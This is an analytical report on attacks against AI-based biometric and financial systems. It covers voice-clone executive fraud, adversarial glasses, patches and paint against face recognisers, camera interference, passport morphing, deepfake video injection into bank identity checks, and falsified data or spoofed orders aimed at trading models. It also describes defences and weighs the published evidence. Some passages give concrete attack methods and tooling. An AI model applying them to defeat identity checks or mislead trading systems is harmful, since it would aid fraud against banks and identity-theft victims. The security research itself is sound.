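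None of this protects a bank whose staff take instructions from a voice they think they know. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (September 2026) concerns Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo. According to Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice*, which summarises the Reuters report, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message in February that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a well-known law firm then confirmed the request. At the chairman's request, the finance department transferred about €95 million, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

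Fideuram noticed irregularities and alerted other banks and the authorities, who helped recover about €53 million. Another €36 million disappeared through a chain of accounts into cryptocurrency, leaving some €6 million unaccounted for in these figures. The account comes from two unnamed people, and both banks declined to comment. Gulf News also describes a case from the year before, in which fraudsters imitated an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad, which he later got back.

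The clone of the lawyer had to convince one person, who had already read a message from his apparent superior and had no particular reason to test the voice. It did not have to match an embedding or repeat a random phrase. The finance department then acted on a genuine order from its own chairman, so verifying his voice would only have confirmed that the order was his. A better check would have been to call the law firm back on a number the bank already had, which would have worked however good the clone was.

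## How can a face recogniser miss a person or take one for another?

A shoplifter whose picture is on a store's watchlist wants the store's camera not to recognise him, a goal that researchers call dodging (Kilany and Mahfouz call it obfuscation). A thief with a stolen phone wants the phone to recognise her as its owner, which is called impersonation. People have tried to achieve both goals by changing their appearance, showing the camera a fake, disturbing the camera's electronics and tampering with the picture that the system stores.

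### Why impersonation is harder than dodging

Many recognisers measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 for most pairs of strangers. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and a new picture of the shoplifter normally scores 0.7 against the one on the watchlist. He has to bring that score below 0.4 to avoid a match, while the thief has to raise her score against the owner's template from about 0 to 0.4 to pass as the owner.

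These distances are similar when measured as angles, at least 21 degrees for the shoplifter and 24 for the thief. An embedding has several hundred dimensions, and a large enough change in almost any direction moves the shoplifter's embedding away from that of his stored picture. But the same random change would leave the thief's score against the owner near zero, because very few directions lead to the owner's template.

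At a false match rate of one in a million, a disguise that made an impersonator look like a random person to the phone would almost never get her accepted as the owner. A stricter threshold makes impersonation even harder, but it also makes dodging easier, because the shoplifter's score doesn't have to fall as far to avoid a match.

### Printed glasses

The best-known attack using a worn object is from 2016. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned glasses frames to attack neural networks that identify the person in a picture from a fixed list. They had white-box access to the networks.

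They began with image files, where they could alter any part of the face. An average change of 1.7 on the 255-level brightness scale was enough for every attempt to succeed. Such a change could not survive in the real world, because printing and scanning a pattern altered its values by 22.9 on average. The researchers therefore used much stronger colours but confined them to the frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture. To impersonate someone, they searched for the pattern that minimised

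(loss for the target, summed over the wearer's photos) + 0.15 × roughness + 0.25 × unprintability

The loss falls as the network becomes more confident that it sees the target. Summing the loss over about 30 photos with slightly different poses rules out patterns that work from only one angle. The search also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and tilted them by up to four degrees at each step, because real glasses move on the face.

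Roughness adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low gives smooth patches of colour, which look more natural and can be recorded accurately by a camera. For unprintability, the researchers took 30 colours that their printer could produce and multiplied a pixel's distances from them together. The product is close to zero if the pixel is near any of the 30. To dodge, they kept these two terms and replaced the first with one that made the wearer's own name less likely. A search took up to about four and a half hours on a laptop, and printing a pair of frames cost 22 cents.

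Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. They tried to fool two networks, one that knew 10 people and one that knew 143. Dodging worked in 80% of one man's photos with the smaller network and in at least 97% of photos in the other five tests. Impersonation was less reliable:

| People the network knew | Wearer | Target | Target ranked first | Target above threshold |
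|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 | Woman, 24 | Male colleague, 24 | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | Man, 24 | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 41 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 24 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The last column is closer to a real access system, which would reject a face it couldn't name with enough confidence. With that rule, two of the six impersonations failed completely. The test had only three wearers and six targets, chosen at random, so it is hard to conclude more than that impersonation is much easier for some pairs of people than for others.

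The younger man could not dodge the smaller network at all until he put on larger frames. He was the only person in its training photos who wore glasses, and the researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. (An attacker who can alter the training data could plant such an association on purpose, as a backdoor.)

Sharif and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Face++, but only with image files. They had black-box access and used the three most likely names that the service returned for each picture, along with its confidence in each. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the attacker and target.

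A system can also miss a person because its detector finds no face in the picture. In another test on image files, Sharif and colleagues hid 19 of 20 faces from a detector then in wide use, and all 20 after adding accessories such as a blond wig and a winter hat.

Two years later, the same group returned to glasses in *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018). This time they trained a network on pictures of real glasses to generate the patterns, because no formula captures what makes glasses look inconspicuous (Wei, Yu and Zhao, *Face De-Identification*, 2026). Other researchers moved on to hats, stickers and masks, which have room for larger patterns.

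### Patches and paint

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (September 2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues made a forehead patch using only similarity scores, without gradients. Their program starts with a blank patch, tries 32 random grey blobs, keeps the one that lowers the wearer's score most, and repeats. The program made roughly 10,000 queries to ArcFace, a widely used open face model.

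On image files, the patch brought 80.7% of genuine pairs below ArcFace's threshold, compared with 2.3% for a plain grey rectangle. FaceNet, which was not used in the search, is easy to fool. The patch succeeded against it 86.4% of the time, but a patch showing part of someone else's forehead, made without any search, also succeeded 68.2% of the time.

Ten people then wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera for a minute. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, and FaceNet did so in 92% to 99%. The researchers give no real-world figures for a plain patch, so some of FaceNet's errors may come simply from covering the forehead. They list outdoor recordings in a table but describe the tests as indoor in their limitations. They tested no commercial system and concede that a guard would probably notice the patch.

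Counting the frames in which a dodging attack succeeds also overstates how well it works. ArcFace still picked the right person in more than a quarter of the frames, and a surveillance system may need only one good match to raise an alarm.

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested an unnamed commercial face recognition camera in March 2026. Five volunteers held a phone near their mouths with a patch on its screen. The researchers had prepared the patches on three open models and relied on them transferring to the camera. The camera reported the wrong identity in 56% of 125 trials, while patches made by three earlier methods and shown on the same phone caused this error in 24% to 28% of trials. A black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not stop the camera from recognising people.

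They had expected smoothing to be unnecessary on a screen, which can show abrupt colour changes better than a printer. Without smoothing, the success rate was 48%. The gap is only ten trials out of 125 and could easily be chance.

Face paint was less effective. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, painted stripes and chevrons on 20 people, took 1,120 photographs (some without paint) and ran them through ten open models. Average accuracy was 99.5% without paint, 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the most effective one. In computer-generated pictures of painted faces, the same design had cut accuracy to 26.2%, so simulation greatly overstated the effect.

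The paint's effect varied widely between models. One version of FaceNet recognised only 48.7% of the faces with the best pattern, but several larger models stayed above 90%. The paint lowered the similarity scores, but often not by enough to prevent a match. In the shoplifter's case, a fall from 0.7 to 0.5 would still leave a match if the threshold was 0.4. Several participants said that their phones' Face ID did not unlock while they wore the paint, which would fit a stricter threshold, but Borsukiewicz and colleagues did not test phones systematically.

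These three studies are evidence that an outsider can sometimes avoid a match, but none of them tested impersonation. Avoiding a match is of little use to someone trying to get into another person's phone.

### Interfering with the camera

An attacker can also spoil the picture inside the camera. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (July 2026), Fitzsimmons and Czajka placed a loop of copper wire around an unmodified Samsung phone and ran a rapidly changing current through it. The resulting field disturbed the circuits that read out the image sensor, and vertical coloured lines moved across the picture. The equipment cost about $3,400, but the researchers estimate that a cheaper version would cost around $400.

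In the test, a phone filmed 50 faces on a laptop screen rather than live people, both with and without interference. Seven recognisers then compared the frames at a false match rate of one in a thousand.

- VeriLook, the only commercial product, made no errors on clean frames but rejected 22% of genuine pairs under interference. It failed on every frame for 11 of the 50 people and on none for the rest.
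- Two models from the open InsightFace project made no errors in either condition.
- Three other face models rejected 5% to 6% of genuine pairs without interference and about 8% with it.
- DINOv3, a general image model from Meta, went from under 1% to 100%.

The 100% figure in the paper's summary therefore comes from a model not designed specifically for faces. The researchers also compared frames from the same clip with one another. A phone would compare a disturbed picture with a clean one from enrolment, which could give a different error rate.

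An attacker close enough to put a coil around a phone could just cover the lens to stop it from recognising its owner. Using the coil would make more sense against a surveillance camera, where a black picture would attract attention and a few faint lines might not. The tests covered only one model of phone, with the coil no more than 3 centimetres away.

### Photos, masks and liveness detection

A thief can impersonate a phone's owner by holding up a photograph instead of using the patterns. The photograph will match the template well because it is a picture of the owner. Liveness detection is needed to stop this kind of presentation attack.

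Some liveness checks use the picture alone, searching for the texture of paper, the fine grid of a screen or the lack of depth in a flat image. Others ask the user to blink or turn their head, which a still photograph can't do. A recorded video may show a blink, but if the system chooses the movements at random, the video is unlikely to show the right ones in the right order. A person in a mask can follow such instructions, so the system also has to examine the skin. Depth sensors help against flat pictures but much less against masks, which have the shape of a face.

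The international standard for testing these checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the check accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects as attacks. Lowering one usually raises the other, as with the two error rates in matching. An APCER is therefore of little use without the BPCER, since a check that rejected everybody would have an APCER of zero.

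As with cloned voices, repeated attempts improve the attacker's chances, and a thief can change the lighting, the angle or the photograph between them.

Liveness detection is less effective against patterned glasses and face paint because the wearer is alive and can blink on request. The check has to flag the pattern itself as suspicious. It also offers little protection if an attacker replaces the camera's signal with a false video.

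### A reflection between face and camera

In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (October 2026) claimed that Pepper's ghost, the nineteenth-century stage trick the paper is named after, could defeat face recognition and liveness detection at the same time. In the trick, a slanted sheet of glass reflects a hidden actor so that a transparent figure seems to stand on the stage.

They put a sheet of ordinary glass at 45 degrees between the camera and the attacker's face, with a tablet lying flat below it. The tablet shows the target's face. The glass reflects about 9% of the tablet's light into the camera, which therefore records

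0.91 × attacker's face + 0.09 × target's face

The tablet has to be much brighter than the attacker for the target to show up. When it is ten times as bright, the highest ratio in the experiment, the two faces reach the camera about equally bright.

No live people took part in this test either; a laptop displayed 100 faces in the attacker's place. The researchers tried five open recognisers but no commercial system. The table gives the share of video frames that each recogniser matched to the target, or to someone other than the attacker or the target.

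| Recogniser | Target, 5% false match rate | Target, 1% false match rate | Someone else, 5% false match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.5% | 0% | 0.1% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% | 5.5% | 0% |
| buffalo_l | 9.3% | 7.3% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 6.1% | 2.8% | 20.4% |
| ArcFace | 6.7% | 0% | 25.3% |

The paper's highest success rate, 32.75% against ArcFace, consists mostly of matches to people other than the target. At a false match rate of 5%, one stranger in 20 passes without any trick, so matching the target in 6% to 9% of frames is only slightly better than chance. The results for AdaFace and buffalo_l at a false match rate of 1% are stronger evidence that the reflection had an effect, but that rate is still 100 times the maximum of one in 10,000 that NIST allows for sign-in. The averages include faint reflections, so the brightest ones may have done better.

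The claim about liveness detection has a more basic problem, which is that the detectors were already failing without reflections. The researchers set three detectors to reject 1% of genuine faces. With strong reflections, the detectors accepted 80% to 96% of frames as live, but they also accepted 90% to 95% of frames that showed the laptop screen without any reflection, even though a face on a screen is one of the most common presentation attacks. Two of the three caught more fakes with the reflection than without it. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that tests on living people would not change their conclusions, but a detector that can tell a screen from a face might give quite different results.

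### One passport photo for two people

In face morphing, a criminal blends photographs of two people into one picture that resembles both. Software marks the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of each face, moves these points to positions in between and averages the colours.

The embedding example shows why a morph, a single picture blended from two people's faces, can match both of them. If their embeddings are at right angles (a similarity of 0) and the morph's embedding is exactly halfway between them, its similarity to each is 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71. A new photograph of either person that scores 0.7 against that person's own picture then scores about 0.7 × 0.71, or 0.5, against the morph, so both people pass a threshold of 0.4.

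Real morphs do not always fall halfway between the two people's faces. Fitzsimmons and Czajka made 100 morphs with a free program to compare with their reflections. Even at a false match rate of 5%, two recognisers never matched a morph to both people, two did so in 4% to 5% of cases, and VGG-Face in 29.5%. But a criminal needs only one good morph and can test candidates at home on an open recogniser before using any.

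The weakness lies in enrolment, when a passport office accepts a photograph supplied by the applicant. A wanted man could have an accomplice with a clean record apply for a passport using a morph of their two faces. If the clerk sees a reasonable likeness and approves the application, the wanted man can travel on a genuine passport. At the border gate he is a live person whose face matches the stored picture, so the document check, the liveness check and the recogniser can all work correctly and still let him through. The intruder who planted a face template on a Windows laptop relied on the same weakness but had to tamper with a database first, whereas here the passport office stores the false picture itself.

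Morph detectors come in two types. One examines a single picture for traces of blending, such as odd textures around the eyes. The other compares the suspect picture with a trusted one of the same person, such as a photograph just taken at the border gate.

Single-picture detectors can be very inconsistent. Fitzsimmons and Czajka trained four on the same data and set them at a level meant to flag 3% of genuine photographs. Two detectors caught all of the 100 morphs, one missed 40% and one missed every morph. The two that caught every morph missed 20% and 50% of the reflected faces from *Ghost Attack*, which combine two people optically. These were small research models, not products a government would buy, but the results suggest that a detector may learn the traces of one blending method and overlook another.

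Passport offices can keep most morphs out of new passports by photographing applicants themselves, with staff watching. Border gates would still need detectors, because morphs would remain in passports already in circulation, many of which stay valid for ten years. A gate can always take a fresh picture of the traveller to compare with the one in the passport. An office that relies on submitted photographs has no trusted picture to compare them with, and if it took one, it could print that one in the passport instead.

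## What happens when the video never came from a camera?

A bank that opens accounts online usually asks for a photo of an identity document and a short video of the applicant's face. Its software compares the two faces and checks that the person in the video is live. But the camera belongs to the applicant, and the software receives only a stream of data that is supposed to come from it. In an injection attack, someone replaces that stream with a different video.

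Attackers feed a deepfake, a computer-made video of a real person, straight into the software because the video keeps its quality and there is no monitor for liveness detection to find. According to Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, a deepfake loses quality when a phone films it from a monitor, and the best liveness checks easily recognise the monitor. The three research detectors in the *Ghost Attack* experiment did not, so the second claim can only be true of better products.

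### Where the false video gets in

Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) reports a talk by Chris Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium Biometrics. He named three points where false video can enter: the camera feed, the app or device, and the connection to the server that makes the decision. He and Carta list the same six methods, which fit those points roughly as follows.

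| Point of entry | Methods | Unchecked assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Camera feed | A virtual camera in software or hardware, a video capture card, or an emulator (a program that imitates a whole phone) | A real camera supplied the video |
| App or device | Function hooking, which changes what a running program does when it asks for a picture | Nobody has altered the app |
| Connection to the server | A man-in-the-middle attack, which swaps the pictures on their way | The server received what the app recorded |

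Some injection methods work much better than others. Allgrove said that emulators "mostly don't work" against products that look for injection. He also said that suppliers disagree about which points they have to protect, and that some may consider the pictures someone else's responsibility once the app has processed them. A bank could therefore buy a well-defended app but leave the pictures unprotected on their way from the app to the server.

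The attacker also has to choose what to inject. Carta's examples include a stolen recording, a video with a victim's face swapped in, and a generated face that belongs to nobody, which helps criminals hide their own identity.

### One attack, two flaws

The false feed gets in because the software doesn't verify the source of its data, which is an ordinary flaw. The browser add-on that never checked whether a click was genuine had the same kind of flaw. The attack then depends on two learned models. The liveness model has to score the video as showing a living person, and the matching model has to find the face similar enough to the one on the document. A liveness model that has learned to look for paper texture and screen grids may find nothing wrong, since an injected video contains neither.

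Testing laboratories divide the defences in the same way. The first draft of the international standard ISO/IEC *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) separates defences against the injection method, which keep the false feed out, from defences against the "instrument", which recognise the false video.

Either kind of defence would be enough if it worked perfectly. If each instead stopped 90% of attempts (an invented figure) and they worked independently, one attempt in 100 would succeed, and someone who tried ten times would have about a 10% chance of getting through. But a trick that gets a false feed past an app will often work again on the same version. After that, only the other defence can stop the attacker, whose chance of getting through in ten more attempts rises to about 65%.

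### Why turning the head no longer proves much

Random requests to blink or turn the head work well against recorded video, but real-time face swapping gets around them. The attacker sits in front of a real camera, and for each frame the software draws the victim's face over the attacker's, with the same pose and expression. When the prompt is to turn left, the attacker turns left and the victim's face turns too. Passing the check therefore shows that someone is responding live, but not who that person is.

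Not every program can do this. In the same talk, Stephanie Schuckers of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte described two face-swapping apps from her laboratory's research. Every frame from one app matched the target person. The other app's output looked convincing at a glance but could not follow movement in real time, and none of its frames matched. Schuckers also found that most of the fakes in the public collections used for training don't match the person they are meant to show. A matching model would have rejected those fakes, so a detector's score on such a collection is weak evidence of how it would handle fakes that do match.

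Mitchell (2025) reports in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* that the security team at iProov, a company that sells face verification, used widely available face-swap tools and virtual camera software to complete an identity check under a false identity. The team worked in a test environment, so the result does not show how many banks' live services would have failed. The US non-profit MITRE published the exercise in December 2025 in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

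### False invoices in China

An older ATLAS case describes how, starting in 2018, two people in China got into a local government's tax system, created a shell company and sent invoices to supposed clients, according to AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023). They passed the face check by using a virtual camera app to present a generated video to the recognition service, which accepted it as the victim, according to Prompt Risk DB's *Camera hijack attack on facial recognition system*, a copy of MITRE's case study.

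The case has some support outside the catalogues. *The Living Dead* (Wang, 2023), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists a 2020 prosecution of criminals who had been exploiting face recognition on a government website since 2018 to create fake tax invoices.

The amount of money involved is less clear. AVID lists fraudulent takings of $77 million, while MITRE (2023) reports losses of over $77 million. The face value of fake invoices, the fraudsters' income and the tax lost by the state can all be very different. The published steps include no search for tiny changes to pixels, although MITRE's term for the case, "adversarial attack", could suggest one. The video may only have needed to resemble the victim and move convincingly.

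Wang's list also includes two young men who created 76 fake accounts at a bank in 2019. At the time of the talk, black markets offered a set of identity photographs for $5, software with video lessons for $300 and a specially prepared device for $250. The whole kit cost $555, so even a few accounts could have paid for it.

### Forty-seven accounts at ABN AMRO

In a more recent case, an Amsterdam court sentenced a 34-year-old man in June 2026 to two and a half years in prison, six months of them suspended, for opening accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. He also has to pay the bank more than €13,000. Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* puts the total at 47 accounts, one more than the prosecution had alleged. The accounts were used for cash withdrawals and for a fraud in which criminals pose as a bank's helpdesk.

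The man altered pictures in three ways. He blended his face with the face on an identity document and submitted the result as a selfie, or he put a blend of the two faces on the document itself. In other cases, he pasted a different photograph of the victim onto the document, taken from social media or an earlier data leak. DutchNews' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that some of the documents came from people who had answered an advert for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy when asked.

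Prosecutors described the crime as an injection of false biometric data and said it involved false videos (quoted in Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*). The court's findings, as reported, cover how he altered the pictures but not how they reached the bank's software. In cases where he had blended his face into the document, he may not have needed false video, because his real face could have passed both the match and the liveness check, as with a morphed passport. The verdict is therefore strong evidence that altered faces passed a large bank's checks dozens of times, but weaker evidence about the use of virtual cameras.

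The bank began to investigate in May 2025 after an internal warning about an account whose passport showed a woman and whose selfie showed a man. The automated check had missed a mismatch that a clerk would have seen at once. According to the police, the man sometimes copied the eyes, nose and mouth from a document onto his own face. The judge noted that the face shape, hair and beard in the pictures were his. A matching model that relies mostly on the middle of the face could accept such a selfie even though it looks like a different person from the one in the document.

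The defendant told the court that he had answered a TikTok post offering easy work, and that a man called "Mick" had offered him cryptocurrency for photos and videos of himself, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam man opened nearly 50 bank accounts*. The judges ordered further examination of his phone to check his story, then convicted him. He may have had help, as police arrested a second suspect on 28 October, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Man (38) verdacht van oplichting bank blijft langer vastzitten*.

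### What the sellers claim

Most of the evidence about the newest tools comes from companies that sell them or sell protection against them. In April 2026, Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof* described JINKUSU CAM, a program for swapping faces during live identity checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. According to VECERT Analyzer, which follows the seller's activities, the program swaps faces in real time using software from InsightFace and, in some accounts, also changes voices. Real-time swapping is plausible, given Schuckers' and iProov's results, but the article names no bank or exchange that the tool has defeated.

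The same article reports a claim by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison, that deepfake injection attacks have jumped by 783%. A year earlier, Carta had attributed the same figure for 2024 to iProov. CaraComp was probably repeating the old number, though two separate rises of 783% are possible. Neither mention gives a starting count, and a rise from 10 attacks to 88 would be nearly the same percentage. A supplier that improves its detection will also record more attacks even if criminals make no more attempts.

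### Checking the device, the eyes and the session

The most direct defence is to make sure that a real camera supplied the video. In device attestation, the phone's security hardware signs a statement about the state of the phone and the app, and the server refuses the session if the signature is missing or the statement shows tampering. An app can also check its own code while it runs. Haider points out in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* that a web page can usually get less information about the device than an app can. A criminal may therefore choose the browser if the bank offers both.

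Strict device checks can also turn away honest customers with older phones. Attestation doesn't help against presentation attacks, because a genuine camera on an unmodified phone will film a mask just as it would a face.

Schuckers described a check that uses reflections in the applicant's eyes. The phone's screen shows random shapes, the camera records their reflections, and the software checks that the right shapes appear in the right order. Face-swap software then has to draw each reflection in real time because the next shape is unpredictable. Schuckers says that this "really raises the bar" for attackers, but the report of her talk gives no error rates. Glasses or bright daylight could hide an honest applicant's reflections. A swap that left the attacker's own eyes visible might also show the correct reflections.

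Other signs of injection are found outside the video. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, issued an alert on deepfake fraud. Haider, whose employer sells identity checks, reports that the alert's warning signs include a customer using a third-party webcam plugin during a live check and a location or device that does not match the identity documents. FinCEN adds that one such sign does not prove wrongdoing.

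NIST requires identity services to look for high-risk internet addresses during remote checks. Partly to catch repeated enrolments, it also recommends device fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its hardware and software. Fingerprinting might have linked some of the ABN AMRO applications if they came from the same phone, but a criminal can change phones.

A bank can also limit the damage from fakes it fails to catch. Haider recommends low limits on new accounts and another check before the first large withdrawal. When setting the limits, the bank has to consider that criminals may open many accounts, since 47 accounts capped at €1,000 each would still let €47,000 through. Limits on new accounts also don't protect an existing customer if somebody uses a false face to take over their account.

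### What the tests cover

The ISO/IEC 30107 tests of liveness detection cover only fakes shown to a real camera. A product could catch every fake in these tests and still accept video from a virtual camera, so passing is not evidence that it resists injected video. Some liveness models may also catch injected deepfakes, but the tests do not measure this.

The European specification CEN/TS 18099 sets out the missing tests for injection attacks. The standards body CEN approved it in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years (CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, 2024). A laboratory looks for an injection attack that works and then tries to reproduce it. The laboratory rates the attack by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment needed, and can test at a basic, substantial or high level. It also checks that the product still accepts genuine users.

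Buyers need both kinds of test, since CEN leaves presentation attacks to the ISO/IEC standards. CEN's specification also excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that can hold the keys for attestation, so a pass may leave one of the main defences untested. Carta, who edited the specification and runs a laboratory that sells such tests, says that no system is invulnerable. The specification's international successor was still under development in February 2026, according to iProov (2026).

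The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys, certifies face verification products. Its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) added deepfake videos to the presentation attack tests, where a camera films them. The Alliance's *Face Verification* page lists injection among the threats that the certification tests for, but Haider writes that the published requirements do not oblige an independent laboratory to attempt such attacks. Both could be right if laboratories may review a supplier's documents instead. Version 5.0 of the requirements increases the number of test subjects at Level 2 and tightens the limits on false acceptances and rejections, to fit NIST's guidelines more closely.

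NIST added controls against injection and forged media in the fourth revision of those guidelines. According to iProov (2025), services at the middle of NIST's three assurance levels must use presentation attack detection and analyse the pictures for signs of AI generation when they verify new applicants remotely without a live session with staff. For later logins by face, they must also assess the integrity of the sensor and its device. NIST recommends, but does not require, that identity services periodically have independent testers try to defeat their fraud defences.

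## How can false market data mislead a trading algorithm?

An attacker can replace the prices that a trading program reads, just as a criminal can replace the camera's video in a bank's identity check. Anyone who controls the messages between the exchange and the program can send it false prices while other traders see the true ones. Gaining that control requires a breach or a dishonest data supplier.

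An attacker can instead place real orders, which the exchange reports to everyone who reads its feed. The data are then accurate but misleading about what people want to buy and sell. The attacker does not need to breach any system, but has to put up money and may lose some of it if other traders accept the orders.

### A small change to the feed

Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, studied the first method. They considered an intruder who intercepts the data sent from a broker to one program, a dishonest broker, and an intruder who has broken into a broker's systems. The last two could mislead all of the broker's customers at once.

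The researchers built three alpha models, each a different kind of neural network. Each input covered 25 minutes of share prices, which software divided into five-minute blocks to calculate the average, variation and direction of prices. The models then predicted whether the price would be higher or lower five minutes later. They were right 66% to 68% of the time on new data, compared with 50% for guessing.

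Prices move too fast for an attacker to calculate a separate change for each input. Nehemya and colleagues therefore prepared a universal change in advance, like those that work on many photographs, which they could add to any 25 minutes of data for a given share. They made it from 120 samples taken over three days in January 2018 and tested it on data from the following six weeks.

On average, the models classified more than 92% of the altered samples as "increase". Half of the test samples were real rises, so the models may have classified many of them as "increase" without the attack. In a second test on 15 shares, the attack changed 40% to 44% of the forecasts, after which 90% to 94% were "increase". The difference between these figures suggests that about 50% were "increase" before the attack. If so, the attack reversed roughly four in five of the forecasts that were not already "increase".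 Random changes of the same size moved the share of "increase" forecasts by no more than two percentage points on average.

A model that forecasts a rise 92% of the time on such a balanced test will be right in between 42% and 58% of cases. Its forecasts have become almost worthless to its owner, although it still appears to work.

The researchers put the change at 0.02% of the share price. It came to $0.266 for shares averaging $1,100 and less than four cents for shares averaging $141. Data errors are common in fast trading, so a broker or regulator who noticed such a difference might well mistake it for one.

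The attack worked least well in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply several times. After a steep fall, a change prepared on normal days was less effective at making a model forecast a rise.

Changes made for one model also worked on the other two, with 93% to 95% of samples classified as "increase" for the two shares tested. An outsider would probably have less success against a private model, because these three models shared their training data and the code that prepared the inputs. Nehemya and colleagues suspect that the shared code gave the models the same weakness, and they see a greater risk for traders who use the same open-source program.

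Traders can also share a data source. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (September 2026) points out that most trading agents that private investors build without writing code rely on the same few free data feeds. An attacker who altered one of those feeds could mislead many agents, even if their models had nothing in common.

### From a wrong forecast to a loss

Nehemya and colleagues did not measure trading profits. A misled program still buys at the real market price, so on average it may lose little more than its trading costs. The attacker would profit only if the false forecasts caused enough buying to raise the price of shares the attacker already held, which the experiment did not test.

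*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Gallagher and colleagues that also simulated the trading. Models read 30 days of altered share prices, with changes about as large as normal daily price movements, and the simulated trades lost about $200,000. That sum is hard to judge without knowing how much money the program was trading, but the experiment shows that a false forecast can lead to a loss.

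Newer models share this weakness. In *Targeted Manipulation* (November 2025), Luszczynski attacked N-HiTS, a recent forecasting network he had trained on daily prices of S&P 500 shares. The network used the last 100 days of prices to forecast the next 20. He had white-box access and could move each price by up to 2% of the share's median price.

Luszczynski searched for changes that made the forecast slope upwards or downwards, rather than changes that made it as wrong as possible, because a trader acts on the direction. One version of the attack doubled the average upward slope between the forecast's first and last days, and another run flattened it to almost zero. The average forecasting error hardly changed, rising from 2.15 to 2.26 in the upward attack, so an owner who monitored only that error could easily have missed the attack.

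The 2% limit is 100 times the change in Nehemya and colleagues' experiment. Daily closing prices are also widely published, so a false one would be easy to check. Luszczynski did not simulate any trades, so his result also applies only to forecasts.

### Why checking the feed is hard

Nehemya and colleagues tested two detectors against their own attack, giving them an unrealistic advantage by training them on the exact change the attacker would use. One detector still failed to find the altered data, and the other found more of it but raised many false alarms. Both got worse as the weeks passed. The researchers suggest that detecting such attacks requires a model of normal prices, which is nearly as hard to build as one that predicts them.

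Luszczynski also found altered prices hard to detect. His detectors were 52% accurate at telling them from real prices for one version of his attack and 56% accurate for the other, barely better than guessing.

Adversarial training helped, but it made the model less accurate on clean data. When altered samples made up 40% of the retraining data, the share of attacked samples classified as "increase" fell from over 90% to about 70%, and accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. A face recogniser that lost some accuracy might still be useful, but an alpha model earns money only from the margin by which it beats guessing, and retraining removed more than half of that margin.

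A simpler defence is to buy the same data from several brokers and discard prices that don't match. This works without having to recognise an attack, even if one broker is dishonest. But a trader has to pay for every feed, and delays or technical faults can make feeds differ briefly even when nobody has tampered with them. A program that trades within fractions of a second may not be able to wait for them to match. Regulators have more time, and Nehemya and colleagues suggest that they compare brokers' records after any unexplained market movement.

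Comparing feeds is no help against the second method, because an attacker's real orders appear in all of them.

### Orders meant to be cancelled

An exchange keeps offers to buy and sell in an order book until somebody accepts or cancels them. Suppose the best offer to buy a share is $9.00, the best offer to sell is $9.01, and a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares at $9.01. He places orders to buy 50,000 shares at $8.98 that he doesn't intend to complete. Other traders' programs treat the large orders as a sign of strong demand, predict that the price will rise and buy his 1,000 shares. He then cancels the large orders. This is called spoofing, and the US banned it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

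Many programs summarise the order book with a measure called imbalance:

(shares wanted at the best buying price − shares offered at the best selling price) ÷ (the sum of the two)

If buyers want 300 shares and sellers offer 500, the imbalance is −0.25, which suggests that the price may fall. A spoofer's false order to buy 1,000 more at the best price changes it to +0.44. But other traders are most likely to accept an order at the best price, which would leave the spoofer with 1,000 unwanted shares. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, explain that spoofers therefore place their orders further from that price, where the orders still influence other traders but are less likely to be filled.

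Fabre and Challet trained a network on orders from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to estimate how each new order would move the price. By their estimate, 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. An honest large order can have the same effect on the price, so this does not mean that 31% of the traders were dishonest.

### Letting an algorithm choose the orders

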